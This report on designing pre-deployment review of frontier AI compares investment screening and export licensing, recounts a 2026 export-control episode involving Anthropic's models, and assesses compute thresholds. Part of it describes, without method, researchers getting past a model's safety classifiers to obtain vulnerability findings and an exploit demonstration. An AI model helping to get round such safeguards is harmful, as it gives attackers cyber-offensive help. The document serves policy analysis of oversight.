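# Designing pre-deployment review of frontier AI: notification, conditional clearance and the power to block

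## What pre-deployment review is and where its models come from

Pre-deployment review is an outside examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer makes it available to others. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A medical regulator can check how well a program reads mammograms if that is its only job, but a frontier model writes software, answers chemistry questions, drafts contracts and carries out long tasks on a computer, and its developer often discovers its other abilities only by testing it.

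Deployment can mean several things, which differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps. A developer can use a model only internally, give a few trusted partners access under contract, or sell access over the internet. In that last case, the model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, filter answers or cut a customer off. The developer can also publish the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

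A review that begins when a model goes "to others" does not cover internal use. Review could start earlier, since thieves can steal a model's weights before its release.

The case for reviewing models before release rests mostly on national security. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes the fear that these models could soon help terrorists or hostile states obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, spread persuasive misinformation tailored to each reader, or carry out devastating cyberattacks on infrastructure. A government that acts only after release can still punish the developer, but it cannot take back what users have already learned or downloaded.

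The argument for government intervention is that developers' own reasons to be careful may not be enough. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up those regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Some AI companies have made voluntary security commitments, but competition and uneven practice leave doubts about how far self-regulation will go. The study also warns that strict requirements could slow innovation, shut out small firms and weaken American companies against foreign rivals. It covers the security of models against theft and misuse, which is narrower than whether a model is fit for release, but the same trade-off applies to release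 decisions, and readers who expect catastrophic harm will accept heavier rules than those who don't.

### From notification to veto

A government that reviews AI models before release must also decide what powers the reviewer has. The weakest is notification, under which the developer must tell the reviewer about a release but the reviewer cannot refuse it. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 created a duty close to this. As Bullock and colleagues describe it, the order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to report on training, on who held the model weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order's reporting duty gave officials no power to stop a release. President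 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A standstill adds a waiting period during which the release or deal may not go ahead. Britain imposes one on purchases of businesses in certain sensitive sectors. Under the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance, the buyer may not complete such a purchase before the government approves it, and a purchase completed without approval is void. The British rule combines the wait with a power to refuse. A standstill could also be designed without that power, so that the release goes ahead when the period ends and officials are better prepared for it.

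Under conditional clearance, the reviewer gives permission that lasts only while the other party meets stated conditions. For example, the US government might let a foreign company buy an American firm that holds sensitive personal data if the buyer agrees to keep the data on separate systems, admit outside auditors and let officials inspect the premises. The contract containing these promises is called a mitigation agreement.

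A veto is the legal power to forbid a release, deal or export outright. In 2017 the US President used this power to stop the investment firm Canyon Bridge Capital Partners from buying Lattice, an American semiconductor company.

Alongside these powers, call-in lets the reviewer open a case that nobody was obliged to submit. This matters because any filing rule needs a boundary, and some cases will always fall just outside it.

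American and British officials have used this whole range for years in screening foreign investment and licensing sensitive exports. Bullock and colleagues surveyed existing US laws for ways to track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models. They concluded that a comprehensive regime would probably need new legislation. They judged export controls likely to see further use, but investment screening unlikely to be useful for direct oversight. Investment screening is therefore mainly an example to follow, while export licensing can also be applied to AI directly, as the US government did with an AI model in June 2026.

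### How investment screening works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, is an interagency body that screens foreign investment for security risk. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of the departments of Defense, State, Commerce, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, a briefing for Congress updated in August 2026, CFIUS can review takeovers that could give a foreigner control of a US business. It can also review certain smaller stakes in companies involved with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and certain purchases of land.

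Suppose a foreign manufacturer agrees to buy an American maker of radar components. The companies must work out whether they have to file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Most deals don't require filing, but many companies file anyway because clearance brings a safe harbour, under which CFIUS gives up, with limited exceptions, its right to reopen the deal. An unfiled deal stays open to review indefinitely, and the President can force the buyer to sell long after signing. In *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, testimony to a congressional commission, Kilcrease (2023) judged that voluntary filing had generally worked well because of this incentive.

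A 2018 law made filing compulsory for some deals. One group involves foreign governments taking a substantial interest in certain sensitive businesses. Another involves American companies whose critical technology the investor would need an export licence to obtain, and the radar company may well be in this group. This rule connects the two older systems, because the export list helps determine which investments must be reported to the government.

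The parties then choose between a declaration, which is short and free, and a notice, which is much longer and may carry a fee. CFIUS's *Filing Guidance* recommends declarations for deals less likely to raise security concerns, but the committee will not advise any particular company which to choose. After a declaration, CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion on what they sent, or open a review on its own initiative. It cannot clear a deal with conditions on the basis of a declaration, so a deal that needs conditions requires a notice.

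In the notice, the buyer must provide organisational charts, annual reports, every side agreement to the deal, and personal details of directors and significant owners. Officials often want more than the regulations require, such as the presentations shown to the investor and an account of which company approached the other first. The review begins only after Treasury staff have checked that the notice is complete and sent it to the member agencies.

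CFIUS bases its review on a three-part risk analysis defined in its regulations. Threat depends on the foreign person's intent and capability to impair US national security. Vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the American business makes it susceptible to such harm. Consequence is the effect that could reasonably follow if the threat actor exploited the vulnerability. For the radar deal, officials would ask whether the buyer answers to a foreign military, whether the company's know-how has military uses, and what a rival's forces could do with it. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat for CFIUS. CFIUS must have credible evidence of the risk and find that other laws do not adequately address it.

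The case moves to an investigation if the review finds a threat that nobody has yet mitigated, if a foreign government controls the deal, or if the deal would put critical infrastructure under foreign control. Officials can negotiate or impose conditions at this stage.

A case can then end in several ways, according to CFIUS's account of the process. If the committee finds no unresolved risk, it tells the parties in writing that it has finished. It can also clear the deal subject to a mitigation agreement. The parties can ask to withdraw, either to abandon the deal or to rework it and file again, but the committee must approve the withdrawal and may attach conditions. If the risk remains and the parties press on, the committee can refer the deal to the President, who alone can prohibit it. To do so, he must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens national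 security, and conclude that no other law gives adequate protection.

Conditions must be reasonably likely to work, and officials must be able to verify, monitor and enforce them. CFIUS publishes sample measures, including limits on who may enter a building, periodic reviews of source code, outside monitors and rights of inspection. One agency leads the monitoring of each agreement.

CFIUS reviews are almost entirely confidential. The law forbids the committee to disclose what companies file, and the committee will not normally confirm that a case exists. This confidentiality makes companies more willing to hand over trade secrets, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the committee decides well.

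Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came into force in January 2022, provides a second design. A single minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, makes the decisions, and a Cabinet Office unit administers the Act. Buyers must notify the government of deals in the sectors most likely to raise concerns or face criminal penalties, and may notify voluntarily in other sectors. The minister can call in other deals, including completed ones that nobody notified, if the minister reasonably suspects a risk to national security. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* statement on call-in limits that power to national security and states that the government does not intend to screen the whole economy. While a case is open, the minister can make an interim order to stop the parties from pre-empting the outcome. Under the UK Parliament's *National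 Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021), that order lapses when the minister either clears the deal or issues a final order, which can attach conditions or block it. The Act differs most from CFIUS in whom it covers, since it applies equally to British and foreign investors, as the law firm Ashurst's *UK National Security and Investment Control Regime* points out.

### How an export licence works

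Export licensing starts with the item to be exported, unlike CFIUS review, which starts with a deal. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses.

The exporter must first classify the item by finding the entry that fits it on BIS's Commerce Control List, which describes items largely by technical characteristics. Items that fall under the regulations but match no entry go into a residual class. An exporter in doubt can ask BIS to classify the item, or ask for an advisory opinion on whether a particular sale needs a licence and would be likely to get one, though a favourable opinion does not bind BIS to grant the licence later. The need for a licence also depends on the destination, the end user and the end use, so the same radar component might need a licence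 for one country but not for another.

If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on applications, requires officials to consider the item, its intended use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence. They may also check the recipient before they decide. BIS can refer the application to the departments of Defense, Energy and State. Defense mainly considers national security and regional stability, Energy nuclear proliferation, and State a wider range of concerns that includes human rights and terrorism. Each department makes its own recommendation, and one that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the legal basis for them.

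When the departments disagree, the case goes to an operating committee, then to a committee of senior appointees, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary and, as a last resort, to the President. The process is elaborate for a dispute over a shipment, but it prevents any single department from being quietly overruled.

Auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that practice was looser than the written rules. BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information. Officials in those departments told the auditors that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that it had removed conditions that were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

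BIS can approve an application, approve it with conditions, return it without action or deny it. It returns an application when the sale needs no licence, or when the exporter has left out information that officials cannot obtain. Before denying an application, BIS sends the exporter a letter stating that it intends to do so, its reasons as far as secrecy allows, and any changes that might lead it to reconsider. The exporter can respond, and can appeal if BIS still denies the application. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, and conditions can narrow it further. It is void from the start if the exporter lied to get it, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

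Two legal tools extend this system beyond physical shipments. One is the deemed export. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Even a conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals, and the usual licence applicants include universities, research institutions and computer companies. If an AI developer's technology came under control, the company might need a licence before some of its own engineers could work on it.

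The other tool is the is-informed letter. BIS uses it to tell one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports, even if those items were not previously controlled. BIS (2024) explains that each letter specifies the items or activities covered, how to apply and how officials will judge applications. The letter binds only its recipient, but ignoring it carries the same civil and criminal penalties as breaking any other licensing rule.

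Is-informed letters are attractive because they are fast. Officials can send one to a single company without writing a rule for all of them. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) recounts that BIS sent letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of a general rule on chip exports to China. The lawyer in that report complained that the letters covered items missing from the public control list and did not treat everyone equally. Both complaints follow from the design, because a letter restricts one company without a general rule, so a competitor with a similar product may carry on selling.

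### Where the comparison strains

Nobody designed these systems for AI models, and three differences limit what a designer can borrow.

A deal or a shipment is a single event between known parties, but AI developers constantly update their models by retraining them, connecting them to new tools, and tightening or loosening their filters. Export licensing is poorly suited to such frequent changes. An exporter may lower the price or correct a customer's address within the same country without telling BIS, but a change outside a short list of such trivial ones needs a replacement licence. CFIUS likewise expects parties to report material changes promptly, and can reject a notice because of one. A reviewer of AI models would have to decide which updates are minor and which need a new review. Reviewing nearly every update would overwhelm the reviewer with filings, while reviewing almost none would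 soon leave the clearance covering a model that customers no longer use. Mitigation agreements are the more promising precedent here because they govern a company's conduct after the deal has closed.

A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them. The President can order a foreign buyer to sell, BIS can revoke a licence, and a developer that sells access over the internet can switch its model off, but none of these steps removes copies already on other people's computers. The difference is partly one of degree, since a foreign engineer who has learned a manufacturing process cannot unlearn it either. This irreversibility is a good reason to require permission beforehand.

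But export law generally does not control open releases, which are the hardest kind to undo. Under Part 734, unclassified software generally falls outside the regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting it on an open website is enough. BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that are ready for a machine tool to turn into a firearm. A rule-maker who wanted to treat model weights differently from other published software could cite these exceptions as precedent.

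The last difference is that the danger of a frontier model comes much more from what it can do than from who buys it. The first part of a CFIUS analysis is threat, defined by the intent and capability of a foreign person, and there may be no foreign person when an American company releases a model to the American public. Vulnerability and consequence translate better, because officials could still ask what the model makes possible and how bad the result might be. Export licensing comes closer, since it begins with the technical properties of the item, though it soon turns to destinations and customers. Customers matter for some AI releases. A developer might reasonably give a model with strong hacking skills to a company that defends hospital networks and withhold it from everyone else. But for a release to millions of unknown users, the reviewer has to judge the capability itself, a kind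 of judgement CFIUS already finds hard. Kilcrease told the commission that the committee assesses technologies of established military relevance fairly easily but struggles to articulate the risk from emerging ones whose full applications nobody yet knows.

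## What happened when export licensing was applied to an AI model

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had to judge the capability of two Anthropic models that were already on sale, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted through an is-informed letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies the case as the first in which the government enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

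Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different protections. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and patching flaws before attackers use them. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. It called this buffer a safety margin, intended to ensure that someone who got past the classifiers would most likely reach something harmless.

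### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. The US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release. If so, the approval had no legal force and gave Anthropic no safe harbour of the kind CFIUS offers.

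Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and also a rival, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how the finding reached the cabinet. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models within 90 minutes.

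At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees. The requirement took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for ignoring it.

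The licence requirement was aimed at foreigners, and on paper Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. But it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, which gave the requirement the effect of a worldwide veto. If Anthropic had already verified who its customers were, the same letter would have cut off far fewer people. The reach of an export control on a hosted model therefore depends partly on what the developer knows about its users.

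Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current techniques. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what would persuade him to lift the requirement and who would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

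On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he now believed appropriate safeguards were in place for a limited return. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained under export control.

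The model with fewer safeguards came back first because officials knew who would be using it. They can vet a hundred named organisations in a way that they cannot vet the public.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Commerce named three commitments in its letter, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for present and future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity. In its own announcement the company described its plans in more detail:

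- It will give designated officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They will be able to test both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- It will investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them.
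- It will set up teams for joint security research and supply computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Commerce also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters). The lawyers at Spencer Fane, who had represented an Anthropic customer against the government, objected that the letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Neither side has disclosed the exact terms of the commitments.

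In 18 days, a veto had become conditional clearance. CFIUS also negotiates conditions, but it does so after receiving a completed filing. Commerce and Anthropic had to work out what clearance would require while customers were already without the product. Commerce ended the shutdown by removing the licence requirement, first for some users and then for all, rather than through the ordinary licensing procedure.

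### How serious was the bypass?

Both sides agreed that Amazon had found a real gap in Fable 5's safeguards. With the method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's science and technology council and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the government's account on social media. He wrote that officials had warned Anthropic about the bypass, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to pull the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported. He considered the flaw grave and compared what it unlocked to a working cyber weapon. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior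 White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and previously known, and objected that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had a stronger case after spending more than two weeks examining the report with Amazon and the government. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. By the company's account,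 the bypass reached only the safety margin.

Outsiders mostly sided with the company. Around 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws, and that the shutdown had deprived defenders of a useful tool.

Anthropic's account of what Amazon's method unlocked is better supported than the government's. The company named the models on which it had repeated the test, while the government has not published its technical case. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier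 models. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary, written while the company badly needed the government's goodwill, but it casts some doubt on the claim that the original safeguards were too weak.

The government had a better argument on the wider question of whether a model with Mythos-level hacking skills should be on public sale. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses. An official could reasonably conclude that such a model should not be sold behind filters that somebody will eventually defeat, even if the first reported failure was trivial. Some officials seem to have been worried well before Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* account that the National Security Agency was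 pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. According to the same account, officials were angry to learn that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

But the remedy addresses the narrow complaint much better than the wide one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The classifier does little about undiscovered bypasses or a foreign intelligence officer with an ordinary account. If those were the government's main worries in mid-June, most of the reasons for them remained at the end of the month.

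### A restriction with no order behind it

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was about to release its next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

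OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 was partially cleared, it opened a limited preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown officials the model's capabilities in advance and told them which partners would take part. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration approved customers case by case, but its criteria were unclear. OpenAI publicly objected to this sort of process becoming the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

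The restriction was brief. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) relayed a report that the White House had cleared the public launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. The company scheduled the release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

In some respects this worked better than the letter to Anthropic. Officials tested GPT-5.6 before its public release, so no customer lost a service already in use. But officials issued no order, so OpenAI had no document to appeal against, officials had no deadline for deciding, and OpenAI's competitors could not tell what would satisfy the government next time.

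Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That was legally accurate, but by late June every developer had seen what could follow a refusal. At the House hearing in July, a member asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, given that Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, had set up only a voluntary system of early access. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The threat cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, however, because according to Axios's source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

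### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter rested on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

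The second provision concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but they knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that such letters in the chip trade usually dealt with specific counterparties. The argument that a spy can open an account from any country would support the letter's breadth, but it would also justify almost any worldwide ban and leave the list of countries with little purpose.

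A more basic problem is that it was unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considered three possibilities. The first is the model's weights, which are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model over the internet, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign engineers, possibly including the people it needed to fix the flaw. The second is the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some answers might help a person build a tool for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help to produce. The third is access to the running model, and the shutdown depended on treating that access as an export.

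Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that reading weak. A deemed export requires a release, but a Fable 5 user types a request and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, source code or design. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

The government's best reply involves distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough access lets a rival copy much of what the model can do, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule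 does not cover finished programs. This is a good answer, though it would be weaker if distillation proved much easier than reverse engineering.

BIS's past advice also counts against the letter. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown's lawyers wrote at the end of June. An agency may reinterpret its rules, but BIS appeared to do so here in a private letter to a single company.

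Congress had been considering a bill to supply the missing power, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network when the Commerce Secretary finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Critics of the letter inferred that Commerce did not yet have the power it was using. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because one chamber's vote does not make a bill law and the members were mainly discussing Chinese companies that rent advanced chips.

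The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action was still urging its passage on 25 June, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). By November, Commerce had issued a regulation restricting China's remote access to advanced computing power (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026). Even the bill would not fully settle the question for AI models, because it covers remote access to items already subject to export law. Commerce would still have to show that a hosted model is such an item.

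### Who had to agree, and who could object

The letter also bypassed the other departments that normally have a say in export licensing. At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that it had not gone through interagency review and told members that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that is-informed letters do not necessarily follow the same process as licence applications. One department may therefore be able to impose a licence requirement alone, even though several can review a company's application for a licence.

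Kessler's answer may be right about is-informed letters in general, but it may not settle this case. The four House members had asked in June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2), which is in the same part of the statute as the power to control emerging technologies. Nothing in his reported testimony addresses that question. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested that BIS be more open in future by publishing technical thresholds in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would know what concerned the government.

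A customer challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and every other statute that might support it, including the emergency powers law that underlies many US sanctions and exempts "informational materials".

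Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026) considered this the most consequential of Legion's arguments in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, an essay proposing a statutory review agency. The doctrine had been central to the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026 to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that Congress gave clear permission when it authorised controls on emerging technology. Legion would reply that permission to control exports does not extend to deciding which AI models Americans may use, even if the order did so only in practice.

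Specialists disagreed on who had the better case. Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter was public, found the government's legal theory at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock was lead author of the 2024 survey of existing authorities, which included a prediction that export controls would be used more on AI. He told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

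Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore left no ruling on whether export law reaches a hosted model. An order this short-lived is hard to test in court. Anthropic had the most to lose and good reason to negotiate a quick return of service, and Legion no longer needed a court order once the service was back. Commerce can still send another letter on the same legal theory, and the next developer to receive one will have to decide within hours whether to obey it.

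## Deciding which models must be submitted

Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic learned that they needed an export licence. Developers could avoid such surprises if the law stated in advance which models they must submit for review. This rule, called the trigger, can depend on the computing power used in training, what the model can do in tests, the developer's size, or whether the model fits an entry on a published list. A call-in power can cover cases that the trigger misses.

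### Training compute

Most laws on frontier models decide which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by a Washington think tank, traces the usual American figure of 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to President Biden's 2023 executive order. California's SB 53 covers models above that threshold if the developer earns at least $500 million a year, and the final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same test. The European Union's AI Act starts lower, with light duties on documentation and copyright from 10²³ operations and heavier ones, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, from 10²⁵.

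Training compute is the easiest property of a model to predict, because a developer has to reserve chips and plan the training run in advance. The developer therefore usually knows before training starts whether a model will exceed the compute threshold.

But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research had found models above the line of 10²⁶ operations especially likely to be capable of catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. Then OpenAI released o1, which improved mainly through reinforcement learning (training by reward) and extra computing time spent on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below the line. Training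 compute also doesn't count the computing power a model uses after release, though the same model often does better when it has longer to work on a problem.

Anthropic supplied stronger evidence against the 10²⁶ line in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, relays the company's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a 10²⁶ line used alone could miss capable models, and said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed.

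The size of that overestimate matters, because a reviewer without the developer's records would have to rely on the same sort of guess. Analysts estimate the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token (a word or a piece of one). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the threshold. After the disclosure, he guessed that they had about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens of training text for each, or 27 trillion tokens in all. The formula then gives 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³), or about 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the threshold. A well-informed outsider's estimate had been wrong by a factor of four,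 enough to change whether the law applied.

Even the developer's own count depends on what the law includes. If the later stages of training account for 20% of the total, the top of the range that Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025, the Opus total rises to about 9.1 × 10²⁵. If a crash also forced the company to repeat a fifth of pretraining, it would have to submit the model only if the repeated work counted, which would bring the total to about 10.6 × 10²⁵. Drafters would also have to decide whether to count computing power spent on generating artificial training data or on an experimental technique that failed. A company near the threshold has an incentive to choose the accounting that keeps its total below it.

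The table applies the 10²⁶ line and the stricter 10²⁵ line to some actual releases. It ignores tests of developer size.

| Release | Training compute | 10²⁶ line | 10²⁵ line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Above 10²⁶ (Epoch AI's estimates, cited by CSIS) | Caught | Caught |
| o1-mini | Undisclosed | Almost certainly missed | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Below 10²⁶ (Anthropic) | Missed | Unclear |
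| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Perhaps 7 × 10²⁵ (Nesov's guess) | Probably missed | Probably caught |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ (Nesov's guess) | Probably caught | Probably caught |

The Sonnet entry rests on what Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced.

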